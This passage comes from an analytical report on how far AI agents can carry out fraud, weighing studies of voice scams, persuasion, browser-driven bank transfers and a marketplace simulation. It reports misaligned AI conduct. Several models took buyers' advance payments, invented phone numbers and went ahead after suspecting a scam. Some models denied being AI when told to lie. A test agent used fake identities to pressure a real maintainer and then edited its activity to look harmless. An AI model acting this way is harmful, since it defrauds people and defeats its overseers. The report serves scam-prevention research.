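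In a later contest, agents competed against one another, again by calling real people. DirectDefense's *Hacking the Human Voice*, the winning security firm's account, describes an agent that persuaded someone to visit a phishing page and read back an error code. This shows that an agent can do this, but the firm gives no success rates. Its staff also monitored the calls and could switch between agents, although the rules forbade them to speak.

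Voice quality was one of ViKing's weaknesses, but synthetic voices may have improved since. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 22 listeners 16 clips of scam calls, each 10 to 15 seconds long and half of them using synthetic voices. The listeners classified only 37.5% correctly. The researchers describe this as worse than guessing, but they counted "unsure" answers as wrong. If a quarter of all answers were "unsure", the listeners got exactly half of the rest right. The safer reading is that they could not tell the voices apart, which fits the researchers' separate estimate that the listeners' ability to discriminate was close to zero.

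The listeners often took pauses and "um" as signs of a human, but the researchers had written the same hesitations into the scripts for both the human and AI voices. For most of the human recordings, no more than half the listeners thought the voice was human. Listeners who had taken part in cybersecurity awareness programmes were also unreliable, averaging 9.6 mistakes in 16 clips, compared with 10 for the listeners as a whole.

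This result is compatible with ViKing's 82%, because a short recording lacks many of the clues that a conversation offers. ViKing's participants complained that it was slow to answer, talked over them, and treated pauses as its turn to speak. DirectDefense reports response times below 0.8 seconds, whereas a quarter of ViKing's calls had average delays of more than 2.1 seconds, so the conversational clues are probably weakening too. Machines may detect traces in synthetic speech that people miss.

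### From clicks to donations

Older trials of automated phishing measured only whether people clicked a link, which takes a second and requires little lasting trust in the sender. In a 2024 study of 101 people by Heiding and colleagues, 54% clicked a link in emails that an AI system had researched and written by itself. The rate was the same for emails by human experts and 12% for generic ones. In a later test on 108 older volunteers, about 11% clicked. These studies showed early on that AI could write a convincing personal email.

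Giving away personal details is closer to what scam workers want from a target during the hook. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan and Such, 2025) randomly assigned 502 people to different chatbots. The chatbots designed to extract personal information obtained significantly more of it than the ordinary ones. The most effective approach was social, and it also kept people's sense of risk low.

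The best evidence on whether AI can persuade people to give money comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In one experiment, 2,888 people held a text conversation and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Some talked to Claude Opus 4.6, and others to one of 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated. Compared with that group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The AI persuaded more people to give something, and those who gave also gave more.

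An AI can persuade strangers to donate money in about ten minutes, and do it better than professionals, but the experiment differed greatly from fraud. The charity was real and famous, the money was a small windfall from the researchers, and the AI did not have to defend a false story against a suspicious bank or a worried relative. When the researchers offered participants a fresh £1 about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect any effect of the conversations. This would not matter in a delivery-fee scam, where the scammer already has the money, but a romance scam needs the victim to keep paying. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

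Their experiments on political opinions also suggest that the AI's advantage comes from the length and speed of its replies. The AI wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while elite debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. A fake lover would find this advantage awkward to use. Gressel and colleagues' agent aimed for messages of 10 to 30 words and waited before sending them, because longer or faster messages would have looked odd from a friend. An agent posing as a customer-service desk could write at length without arousing suspicion.

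An AI that only matches coached debaters is still more persuasive than a scam gang needs. Those debaters shifted opinions by 9.7 percentage points, about twice the 4.7 points for ordinary people recruited online. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate also had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' feeling that their partner had lied. That is worrying for fraud, although people may check more carefully when their own savings are at stake.

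### A trial that would settle the question

A better trial could remove most of these weaknesses, although no ethics board would let researchers take people's savings. It would start with adults of all ages who have agreed to take part in studies involving deception at some unannounced time. Weeks later, each would get a message from a stranger, randomly assigned to be an agent, a person, or a person using an LLM to draft messages. The insiders described this last arrangement as current practice. The human side would need at least 20 people with experience in sales or fundraising, so that no single personality could determine the result.

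Participants would not have to reply. Those who lost interest would count as failures for the partner writing to them, so the trial would test each partner's ability to attract interest as well as build trust. After a month or two, every partner would ask participants to move part of the $50 the researchers had paid them for an earlier task into a sham investment. Half the participants would first see a warning like those banks display. The researchers would intercept any transfers, return the money and explain everything. The trial would also need the protections that Gressel and colleagues used, including screening for distress, daily monitoring and rules for stopping.

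If the true rates were 46% and 18%, a trial with about 40 people per group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Real money would probably lower both rates. To distinguish 10% from 5%, the trial would need about 430 people per group, or nearly 1,300 across the three. People may also be more willing to part with $50 they recently received than with their pension, but this would affect all the groups, so the comparison between them would largely hold.

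The researchers should also estimate how much worse the agent does than a person, if it does worse, instead of only testing whether it does better. An agent that costs a tenth as much as a worker and succeeds a fifth as often still brings in twice as many payments for every dollar spent on conversation. An operator with plenty of targets would therefore benefit from using the agent, but not if each new target requires an expensive account.

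## Can an agent carry out the steps around the conversation?

Once a victim trusts an agent, someone or something still has to log in to websites, fill in forms and move the money. The first demonstration that an agent could do this while talking to the victim came in October 2024.

### A caller with a web browser

In *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024) connected GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can hold a spoken conversation, to a web browser. The agent could open and read pages, click and type. The researchers chose five scams from the Texas attorney general's list of common scams and ran each five times. In the most complicated scam, the agent posed as the victim's bank, asked for login details, signed in during the call and transferred money out. The websites were real, and the researchers checked afterwards whether the login had worked or the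 money had moved.

| Scam | Successes in 5 attempts | Browser actions | Length of call | Cost of a successful call | Cost per success, counting failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking over a Gmail account | 3 | 5 | 112 seconds | $0.28 | $0.47 |
| Taking over an Instagram account | 2 | 4 | 77 seconds | $0.19 | $0.48 |
| Transferring cryptocurrency | 2 | 16 | 122 seconds | $0.12 | $0.30 |
| Posing as a tax official to get a gift card | 1 | 13 | 86 seconds | $0.17 | $0.85 |
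| Transferring money from a bank account | 1 | 26 | 183 seconds | $2.51 | $12.55 |

The agent succeeded in 9 of 25 attempts, or 36%. Five attempts per scam are too few to rank the scams, since one success in five is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 70%. Fang and colleagues calculated costs from only the successful calls. The costs in the last column of the table include failed calls, assuming each costs as much as a successful one. This raises the cost of a successful bank transfer fivefold to $12.55, which is still very little for access to someone's bank account.

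For many of the scams, most failures happened because the agent misheard something, such as a password. The agent also often made mistakes on the bank website's complicated pages. Even in the successful transfer, it had to retry five failed actions.

The researchers played credulous victims who gave up their passwords with little resistance. The 36% therefore measures how well the agent handled the websites and the call, not how often it could steal from a stranger. In the ViKing calls, the listeners were study participants, but the agent's task ended once it had the secret. Badhe (2025), in *ScamAgents*, built an agent that could plan a whole scam call and remember what had been said, but tested it only in text and on simulated victims.

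GPT-4o is now several generations old. Newer models make far fewer mistakes on websites and probably fewer in recognizing speech, so the 36% is weak evidence of what an agent could do today.

### Tests of the separate tasks

The best recent evidence on browsing comes from a study of agents as potential victims. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 363 scam websites to test whether shopping and browsing agents would fall for them. It also built 53 legitimate sites for comparison, where agents based on six different models completed between 94% and 100% of tasks such as making a payment. But these tasks were much easier than robbing a bank account. Agents averaged only about three actions per task across all the sites, which ran on the researchers' own computers, where no bank was looking for fraud.

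*RepliBench*, a 2025 set of tests from the UK government's AI Security Institute, was designed to assess whether an AI system could copy itself across the internet and fund itself. It also covers several other tasks a scam agent would need to do. Agents could handle cryptocurrency transactions and had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money. Another test required them to register an account with a cloud-computing company, including simulated email and text-message checks.

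For 15 of the 20 types of task, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. A model can meet this lenient standard by succeeding only about 7% of the time, if the attempts are independent. That success rate may be good enough for registering accounts, because an operator can keep trying, but it is much less useful for talking to a victim, who is unlikely to give the agent ten chances.

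The AI Security Institute later reported that success rates on 11 of these evaluations rose from under 5% for the best model of early 2023 to over 60% for two models by summer 2025. It warned that the tasks were simplified versions of real ones. For example, a simulated text-message check tests whether an agent can enter a code, but not whether a real company would find the new account suspicious.

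All the models completely failed a test that required them to pass a bank-style identity check by producing a selfie and a matching identity card for an invented person. The institute expected newer image generators to improve the results, and criminals already have other ways past these checks. SmarterArticles' *The AI Fraud Factory* (2026) describes a kit that fraud rings use to forge the necessary pictures.

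Keeping many conversations apart looks like a more ordinary software problem. *Anansi* (2026), a study of job scams, describes a system that uses an LLM to pose as a job seeker and draw out scammers. It stores a separate invented identity for each conversation, so its details stay the same even if the scammer changes apps or hands over to a colleague. But researchers monitored every conversation and stepped in when the LLM's replies seemed suspicious or artificial. A scam agent with hundreds of victims would have to catch such mistakes itself.

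### Fake identities on a real website

In July 2026, an agent created several fake identities and used them to pressure a real person, although nobody had told it to. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes the incident, which happened during tests of whether agents could hack into a simulated network. One agent, running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, tried to insert malicious code into a real software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It researched the project's maintainers and used the fake identities to press one of them to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

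This is stronger evidence than a simulated registration test because both the website and the person were real. The agent also persisted after someone challenged it publicly. It edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered a new identity. Later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

The attempt failed, though, and it wasn't a scam for money. The institute had given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. It found unauthorised actions in only 10 of 122 runs, and it isn't sure whether the agent always understood that it was dealing with the real world. The incident also doesn't show that an agent could open a bank account, which requires much more proof of identity than a GitHub account.

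### What personal agents do lawfully

Ordinary customers can now use agents for many of the tasks a scam requires. OpenAI sells personal agents called Dots, which run on its GPT-6 Astra model. Each has its own cloud computer, can work around the clock and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to *dots のご紹介* (2026), OpenAI's Japanese announcement of the product. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (December 2026) gives everyday examples. A Dot can notice a price cut on a recently bought television and start a refund request once its owner approves. It can also help build a small business's website and keep looking for potential customers.

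Other products handle correspondence. Fortune (2026) reported in August that ChatGPT on a Mac can search a user's text messages, draft replies and send them. OpenAI (2026) also offers businesses agents that answer customers, use company systems and take approved actions.

These are the company's descriptions of what it sells, not independent measurements of how reliably the agents work. Still, finding leads, remembering a customer and following up after a silence are much like the work of the hook and line stages. An operator would only need to get an existing agent to do these things for a scam.

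Lawful users make an agent's job easier by letting it use accounts they opened in their own names. They also keep some control over it. For example, OpenAI's earlier ChatGPT agent stopped and asked the user to take over when a task required a login, according to OpenAI's help page. A scam operator who wants an agent to work unsupervised would have to avoid such interruptions and use accounts that can't be traced to the operator.

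### Accounts, websites and money

None of these experiments shows an agent obtaining accounts that survive a platform's checks for long enough to run a scam. Even if a new account passes registration, it is likely to attract complaints once it writes to hundreds of people. A laboratory test with a simulated platform cannot show how long an account would last, which largely determines the account's cost per conversation.

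Building a fake website is easier than keeping it running. Wu and colleagues started with 88,009 web addresses that people had reported as scams, but recovered complete pages from only 9,152, nearly half of them from an internet archive. Some of the losses were probably due to incomplete copies, but scam sites also disappear quickly. The team used a coding assistant to restore missing pages on their scam sites, then reviewed the results by hand. The rebuilt sites had to work only for short tests, whereas a fake investment site has to stay online for weeks.

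None of these experiments covered laundering either. Sending cryptocurrency in a test shows that an agent can operate a digital wallet, but not that it can turn stolen funds into money that is safe to use. Gangs rely on other people for much of this work. *A World of Deceit* (Amerhauser and Goodwin, 2026) lists criminal networks and political protection among the factors that help scam centres grow. An agent can message a money launderer, but it has no obvious way to replace the launderer's contacts or persuade the police to leave a gang alone.

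### Phone farms

The most detailed recent account of scam infrastructure for sale is *FunFoneFarm and the Off-the-Shelf Scam Economy* (Elizen, Santos and Sell, July 2026), which describes how researchers at the security company HUMAN acquired a phone farm and took it apart. A phone farm is a rack of phones, or just their circuit boards, that one person controls from a computer. Each phone can run its own accounts, so the activity appears to come from many ordinary users. According to the mobile industry body GSMA, the related SIM farms use hundreds or thousands of SIM cards to send traffic that fraud filters struggle to distinguish from real customers' traffic.

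The farm's own AI helps the operator write and test the scripts that control the phones. HUMAN's researchers describe it as "not an autonomous agent running the farm", which is a fairly modest claim from a company that sells products to detect this kind of fraud and benefits if customers think the threat is serious. Separate chatbots, also on sale, hold the early conversations on dating apps and filter out people who seem unlikely to pay.

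The report's budget includes people to chat with victims. They cost $480 a month in the version that rents its phones. In the version that buys the equipment for $5,000, they cost $250 a month, more than half of the $450 in running costs. The budget therefore doesn't support the further claim in the report's conclusion that bots can replace compounds full of coerced workers with "a subscription and a prompt".

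The headline figure for the rented version, $2,790 a month, is also wrong. The items in the budget add up to $2,970, so someone probably swapped two digits. *Researchers Warn of AI-Enhanced Phone Fraud Ecosystem* (Muncaster, 2026) repeats the lower figure. The budget covers 25 virtual phones but only one phone number for registering accounts, at $50 a month. If every phone needed its own number, the total would be $4,170. The budget also leaves out the cost of receiving and laundering money.

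The researchers set up dating profiles and over several days received one full investment pitch and several attempts to sell them adult subscriptions. They inferred from the number of messages that many of the senders were automated. In a separate job scam, the conversation stopped when the researcher didn't name a payment service the supposed employer could use. The report attributes this to a bot that could not continue without confirming payment, though a human worker following a script might also have got stuck.

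Another conversation suggests that some operators don't need to run a fake investment site or take payments from victims. An account calling itself Lisa sent the researchers to a legitimate trading platform through a referral link that would have earned the operator a commission on deposits. This scheme would be much easier to automate than a fake investment site, because the platform handles the money. Referral links also give the platform a record of which affiliate referred each customer.

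Elizen (2026), in *What happens when cybersecurity researchers intentionally take the bait from a scammer?*, wrote that the team had seen one operator manage hundreds of conversations at once. The post doesn't explain how they could see this while posing as victims. If true, it would show that automation makes an operator far more productive, though a person is still involved. Eric Huber, who investigates fraud at TD Bank, described the tools similarly at a security conference in August 2026, saying they "help some poor person do the scamming" (quoted in SmarterArticles).

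### What would demonstrate the whole

In experiments, agents have done many of the separate jobs in a scam, but doing them all in sequence is harder. If an agent had a 90% chance of completing each of six steps, it would complete all six only 53% of the time. The steps also affect one another. An account ban mid-scam could cut the agent off from all its victims, and an agent that wrongly believes it has received a payment may stop asking for it. In RepliBench, some models reported finishing tasks on which they had taken no action.

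The AI Security Institute makes a similar distinction about its own tests. A model that fails at a necessary part of a task probably cannot do the whole task, but success at every part doesn't guarantee that it can. For scams, even failing at a necessary part is weaker evidence, because an operator can supply whatever the agent cannot obtain.

A full demonstration would give an agent a goal and a budget, but no accounts. Messaging services and a bank would cooperate with the researchers but still apply their usual checks. The agent would have to register its own accounts, set up any website it needed, find targets among volunteers recruited as in the trial proposed above, and receive money from them. The researchers would record each time a person helped the agent and count that attempt as a failure. They would also report how many of the people contacted paid, and the total cost of all attempts,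 including failed ones.

A more limited test could give the agent accounts and a website at the start, which may be closer to what a gang would do. None of the experiments so far meets even this standard. A gang's server logs could provide equivalent evidence if they recorded an agent finding a victim, holding the whole conversation and confirming the payment without a person stepping in.

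## Will commercial models run a scam when told to?

Commercial developers train their models to refuse to defraud people, and some models do refuse. Others comply almost every time, particularly when the instructions make the scam sound like ordinary selling.

### Ten models selling free furniture

The most direct evidence comes from a marketplace simulation by Squire, who works for the security company F-Secure. Squire gave the seller model the offer, the fee and the payment accounts, and instructed it to get the buyer to send money. The instructions did not contain the word "scam" or any trick for getting round safeguards. In each conversation, the same model played both seller and buyer. Each of the ten models ran 30 conversations with each of four types of buyer, or 120 per model.

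Squire counted a buyer as having paid if, before delivery, they sent any money to an account the seller had named. A human coder who checked 100 conversations agreed with 92% of the automated labels. Buyers paid in advance in 737 of the 1,200 conversations, but the rate varied greatly by model.

| Seller | Refused, or warned the buyer | Buyer paid in advance | Seller agreed to payment on delivery | Buyer left, or nothing settled | Paid although the seller had considered that it might be a scam |
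|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1 | 104 | 2 | 13 | 9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 102 | 10 | 8 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 13 | 99 | 4 | 4 | 29 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | 0 | 92 | 1 | 27 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | 0 | 90 | 29 | 1 | Reasoning hidden |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 | 89 | 12 | 19 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 78 | 41 | 1 | 65 |
| Muse Spark | 55 | 58 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 25 | 88 | 0 | 25 |
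| Grok 4.7 | 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None paid |
| All | 196 | 737 | 188 | 79 | 133 |

The cheapest models were among the most likely to comply. DeepSeek, Nemotron, Qwen and GLM each cost less than half a cent per payment, even counting the buyer's side of the conversation, and each got the money at least 74% of the time. If Grok refuses, an operator can therefore switch to a cheaper model that is more likely to comply.

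A model from a well-known developer was not necessarily cautious either. Buyers paid OpenAI's GPT model in three quarters of its conversations. Squire ran 40 extra conversations in which the model reasoned at greater length before each reply. The model still took money from all 30 of the less suspicious buyers, but from none of the ten most suspicious.

### What it took to make each buyer pay

All four types of buyer wanted the furniture and were willing to pay for delivery, but they differed in what they needed before sending money to a stranger.

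| Buyer | What the buyer needed | Paid in advance | Payment on delivery | Seller refused or warned | Left, or nothing settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credulous | An account to pay into | 227 | 25 | 45 | 3 |
| Progressive | Also a delivery time within a day or two, and terms that didn't change | 227 | 32 | 40 | 1 |
| Cautious | Also some reassurance, such as paying only half in advance | 233 | 19 | 47 | 1 |
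| Guarded | Signs of a real person who could be found again | 50 | 112 | 64 | 74 |

The cautious buyer paid slightly more often than the credulous one. The rates were close because the instructions allowed the seller to offer a half payment, which was one of the things that would satisfy the cautious buyer. The seller's instructions matched the buyer's so well that payment nearly always followed once a seller was willing to play its role. The results for the first three buyers therefore show how willing the sellers were, but very little about how persuasive they were.

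The guarded buyer was a harder test because half payments didn't help. This buyer wanted a full name, a phone number or a profile with some history, and the seller's instructions contained no number or full name. Some models made them up. Although neither had been told to invent an identity, Kimi made up a phone number in 16 of its 30 conversations with this buyer and DeepSeek did so in eight, and the buyer paid every time.

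A real buyer could have called the number, which would have exposed the seller, because all the numbers that sellers invented were in a range reserved for fiction. In the simulation, neither side could leave the chat, and the guarded buyer had instructions to accept a phone number as good enough. An operator could supply a working number, though, so Squire advises buyers to treat any name or number given in a chat as unverified.

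Squire also rates Kimi as the only model that could reliably get money from all four buyers, meaning at least 60% of the time with each. Kimi got money from the guarded buyer in 19 of 30 conversations (63%). With so few conversations, its true rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 78%.

### Sellers that suspected a scam

Many models write out private reasoning before they reply. Squire checked the seller's messages, and its reasoning where readable, for signs that the seller had recognised the scam, and found them in 472 conversations. The seller refused or warned the buyer in 194 of these and agreed to payment on delivery in 136. The buyer paid in advance in 133.

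Suspicion made sellers more careful. When the seller stayed in its role, the buyer paid in 48% of conversations where the seller had suspected a scam, and in 85% of those where its readable reasoning showed no suspicion.

Squire writes that in the 133 cases the seller "knew it was scamming", which is too strong. The coding rules counted any passing doubt, even if the model wondered whether this was a scam and decided that it wasn't. In one quoted example, Claude Sonnet 5.5 concludes that the arrangement seems legitimate because "I do intend to deliver". This reasoning has some basis, since the instructions never said that the furniture didn't exist. Pressing for payment in advance while discouraging collection is typical of this scam, but a model could have been playing an honest but pushy seller.

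In other cases, which are harder to excuse, Kimi and DeepSeek identified a possible scam in their reasoning but went ahead because they treated the exchange as role-play.

The ambiguity matters when judging the models' honesty, but it doesn't make them less useful to a criminal. A real operator has no reason to tell the model about the scam either. Squire suggests that models should check what the other person could lose instead of whether they themselves are being honest. A model acting as a seller would then insist on payment on delivery, whether or not it had worked out the operator's intentions. This would annoy some honest sellers who need a deposit.

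The figure of 133 is also a poor way to compare models, because it only counts conversations in which the model showed signs of considering that there might be a scam. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 account for 90 of these cases, though they took the buyer's money less often than most of the others. Buyers paid Nemotron and Qwen 181 times, but none of those conversations count because Squire found no sign that either model had considered the possibility.

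### Protecting the buyer without refusing

Buyers paid Kimi 99 times and Opus 25 times, even though Kimi refused or warned the buyer in more conversations (13, compared with seven for Opus). Safety tests often count how many harmful requests a model refuses, which would make Kimi look safer than Opus.

While still playing the seller, Opus agreed in 88 conversations that the buyer would pay nothing until the furniture arrived, so the buyer would lose no money if the seller never turned up. In 44 of these, it said openly that it would not follow the script and then wrote an honest seller's reply. Sonnet and GPT also agreed to payment on delivery, nearly always with the guarded buyer, but their messages gave no sign that anything was wrong.

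A test that counted only refusals and warnings would also give Sonnet, GPT, Qwen, GLM and Nemotron a score of zero, although the number of buyers who paid them ranged from 78 to 102. Muse would look fairly good on such a test because it stopped to warn the buyer in 46% of its conversations, but the buyer paid in 48%. Squire therefore recommends scoring what happens to the other party's money.

When Grok refused, it nearly always did so in its first message, so an operator would know at once to try another model. An agent that quietly agrees to payment on delivery also protects the buyer, and it wastes the operator's time and listings in conversations that look like ordinary sales. Neither behavior warns the buyer, who may meet a less scrupulous seller next.

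A warning could also protect the buyer in future, but only if it reaches them. In assisted operation, the person pasting replies into the chat would delete it, but in autonomous operation nobody checks the messages, so the buyer might read it.

In four conversations, Muse warned the buyer but asked for money again in its next message, and in three of those the buyer paid. In one, the buyer dismissed the warning as a prompt injection (text planted to hijack a model's behaviour), and the seller then resumed its pitch. Muse's buyers reasoned this way about warnings in 35 conversations. A human buyer is unlikely to make that mistake, but an AI shopping assistant might.

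### Weaknesses of the simulation

Because the same model played both sides, a seller's success could reflect its own skill or the buyer's gullibility. If a developer made a model more suspicious, it would be harder to scam as a buyer, and that alone would make it look safer as a seller. Squire proposes using one fixed model as the buyer. The buyers also knew they were in a simulation, which may have made them more cooperative.

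The study covers one scam in one city, in English, at one price. Its prompts are now public, so future models may recognise the test.

Some current models already suspected that the scam wasn't real. Squire found signs of this in 90 of the 934 conversations with readable reasoning, including 38 by Opus and 32 by Kimi. One clue for Opus was a payment address that used a domain reserved for examples. Squire thinks this suspicion may have made the models look slightly safer than they are, because it occurred mostly in models that did not play along, but that reason doesn't fit the other figures. Opus stayed in its role in all but seven of its conversations and Kimi in all but 13, so at least 50 of the 90 must have come from conversations in which the model played the seller. Kimi was also one of the most willing sellers. A model that thinks nobody real will lose money may feel free to continue,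 so suspicion could also have made the models look less safe than they are.

### Advice to a human criminal

A study by the AI Security Institute reached a much more reassuring conclusion. Mai and colleagues tested 14 models on three kinds of fraud: romance scams, impersonation of a chief executive and identity theft. They wrote versions for criminals with different skills, some stating a criminal purpose and others an innocent one. They asked each model a fixed series of 12 questions, two for each stage of the fraud, and ran each of the resulting 20,088 evaluations five times.

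Another model graded the answers from 1 to 6, using scales the researchers developed with law-enforcement experts. On the scale for practical usefulness, a refusal scored 1, generic information 2, and material ready for immediate use 4. The two highest scores required the model to create a tool that could carry out tasks. Of the answers, 88.5% scored 1 or 2, and 5.6% scored 4 or more. Answers to questions with an innocent purpose scored 0.86 points higher on average.

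Two of the models were open-weight models that other people had modified to remove their safeguards, and 22.5% of their answers scored 4 or more. Safeguards mattered more than size, since the model with the highest predicted average was one of these two, a small version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

The AI Security Institute's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, a summary for general readers, goes further, describing the high-scoring answers as "almost entirely concentrated" in open-weight models with weakened or missing safeguards. The paper's own figures make that doubtful. The researchers ran some models with several reasoning settings, and the number of evaluations implies 31 configurations in total. The two modified models had one configuration each. If every configuration faced the same questions, these two produced only about a quarter of the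 high-scoring answers. The other models would have given such an answer about 4% of the time, and a criminal can ask repeatedly.

The two studies' results are compatible because advising a criminal and talking to a victim are different tasks. A marketplace scam consists largely of messages like "Yes, it's still available", which would be useless as criminal advice.

The instructions also differed. Even the innocent versions of the advice questions asked about methods of deception, whereas Squire's instructions asked for a sale. The newest models in the advice study date from 2025, so it can't show how the models of late 2026 would answer the same questions.

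### Simulations with a scammer and a victim

*The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also tested one of those older models, but had it carry out the scam itself, with very different results. The study had eight models play both scammer and victim in ten types of fraud. It paired every model with every other and with itself, in English and Chinese, for 18,648 conversations of up to ten turns. Two people checked how each conversation ended.

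Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the least practical help of the 14 models in the advice study, but it was the most successful scammer in English in Yuan and colleagues' simulations, reaching its goal in 14.5% of conversations. The researchers presented the exercise as research into scam prevention, so the result doesn't prove that the model would have done the same for a criminal. It does show that the model was able to run a scam despite its low score in the advice study.

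Across all the models, scams succeeded in only 4.1% of the Chinese conversations and 5.4% of the English ones. The victim explicitly identified the scam in 37.9% of the Chinese conversations and 32.6% of the English ones. Most of the rest ran out of turns or broke down, and the researchers found the breakdowns were mainly due to the models' safety measures.

These success rates are less than a tenth of the 61% in the marketplace simulation, probably in large part because the victims had different instructions. Yuan and colleagues told the victim to behave like an ordinary person who wanted to know what was going on, while Squire told the buyer to want the furniture and to pay once certain conditions were met. Yuan and colleagues warn against reading their figures as estimates of how often real scams succeed.

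Squire used the same model on both sides, which makes it impossible to tell how much of a result came from the model's skill as a scammer and how much from its gullibility as a victim. When different models were paired, Qwen-Max succeeded as a scammer in only 0.4% of English conversations, but it was the most gullible victim, falling for 16.5% of scams.

Yuan and colleagues left out OpenAI's GPT models because they refused at the first turn, however the researchers phrased the task. A newer GPT model played the seller in all 120 of its conversations for Squire. OpenAI's safeguards may have changed, but the simplest explanation is that Yuan and colleagues' instructions openly described a scam and Squire's didn't. A refusal rate measured with openly criminal instructions is therefore a poor guide to how a model behaves when the operator doesn't mention the scam.

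OpenAI's own test, MakeMePay, is older and uses openly manipulative instructions. Inspect's *Make Me Pay* documents a version that works with other companies' models. In it, one model plays a con artist and another plays a "mark" who has been given $100. The con artist tries to talk the mark into donating some of it. The score depends on how often the mark pays and how much.

In 2024, Sherwood News reported that OpenAI's o1 model got the mark to pay in about 25% of MakeMePay tests before the company added safety measures and about 11% afterwards. MakeMePay is meant to measure persuasive ability, but the drop suggests that it also measures whether a model will attempt the scam. A low score could therefore mean that the model cannot persuade or that it does not attempt to.

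The latest published use of this test appears to be on GPT-4.5. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) describes that model's release and safety testing. Kowatek's *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is better at convincing other AIs to give it money* reports that GPT-4.5 was particularly good at getting donations from GPT-4o. That was nearly two years ago, and GPT-4o is a much weaker opponent than a current model would be. Persuading a model to donate spare, imaginary money is also quite different from committing fraud.

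A newer benchmark, FraudBench, by Wei and colleagues (2026), assesses AI deception from a legal point of view. Squire considers it the closest existing work on whether models are inclined to commit fraud. However, each scenario is a single exchange with a user, and the benchmark scores the model's reply, not what happens to a victim. It would therefore miss a seller that begins honestly and invents a phone number three messages later.

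### Admitting to being an AI

A model could also protect a victim by disclosing that it is an AI when asked whether it is human. Gressel and colleagues put five such questions to the agent from their week-long trial, running it on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7. They asked each question 20 times per model. The agent was instructed to maintain a human persona, and it did not disclose that it was an AI in any of the 300 attempts.

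Some newer models are more willing to admit to being an AI if the operator gives no instructions about it. *RealityTest* (2026), a benchmark from the AI Security Institute, gave 17 text models roles such as customer-service agent and then asked them directly whether they were human. They admitted to being an AI between 8% and 92% of the time. GPT-4o did so in 13% of cases and the later GPT-5.1 in 86%, so this behaviour can improve greatly between models from the same company. But admission rates were lower in scam-like scenarios than in customer service, even though the instructions never mentioned whether to admit to being an AI.

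That improvement mostly disappears when the operator tells the model to lie. The researchers took the three best text models and the three best speech models and added a single sentence forbidding them to say they were AI. The models then admitted being AI only 3% to 27% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 admitted it nearly 90% of the time when it had no role to play, but less than 5% of the time with the added sentence.

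An earlier study of six text models, *Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026), found the same weakness. Admission rates were below 1.5% when the instructions forbade admission, and stayed below 25% even with a conflicting instruction to always disclose. Gausen and colleagues argue that developers should train models to answer this question truthfully whatever the operator says. Some developers may have done so since, as none of these tests covers models released in the second half of 2026.

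A model may also fail to disclose that it is an AI without being told to lie. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) asked 16 open-weight models about their knowledge and expertise. They mentioned being an AI in more than 99% of answers under neutral instructions, but in only 36.2% on average when given a professional role. Models playing a financial adviser, a natural disguise for an investment scammer, mentioned it in 35.4% of answers to the first question. The questions didn't directly ask whether the model was human, so a model could leave out that it was an AI without lying.

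Even if models always admitted to being AI, this would mainly help people who ask. Gausen and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that an operator would then have to risk being asked or work to suppress the answer. For *RealityTest*, 784 people wrote or spoke what they would say next to find out whether they were dealing with a human. Only 31% of their responses asked directly. Direct questions were especially rare in dating scenarios, probably because a genuine match might take offence.

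## What disrupted operations show about automation

No public case clearly shows an agent finding a victim, persuading them to pay and receiving the money with no person involved. The best documented cases come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which publish accounts of operations they have banned. In most of these, people sent the messages and took the money. As of early December 2026, no police case, court filing or phone company report appears to show software running a complete scam either. A network of fake dating apps came closest, because AI personas did most of the talking and the apps charged users automatically.

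### Who sent the messages

The two companies seldom say how much of an operation ran by itself, so the grades in the table below rest partly on clues. An operator who types requests into ChatGPT has to copy each answer into another app, so the operation counts as assisted. An operator who uses an API, which lets other software call a model, can have that software send the replies, though a person might still approve each one. Hiring is another clue, because a gang that is recruiting people to chat with victims has not automated much of the chatting.

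| Operation, and when the provider reported it | Hook | Line | Sinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romance bot on Telegram, August 2025 | Assisted | Assisted | Probably assisted |
| Fake dating agency, February 2026 | Autonomous chatbot, once people had placed the ads | Semi-automated | Assisted |
| Fake law firms, February 2026 | Assisted | Assisted | Assisted |
| Network in Poipet, Cambodia, July 2026 | Assisted | Assisted | Assisted |
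| Fake dating apps, September 2026 | Autonomous for AI personas | Autonomous for AI personas, semi-automated for real people's profiles | Automatic charges for using the app |

### Scammers who asked a model what to write

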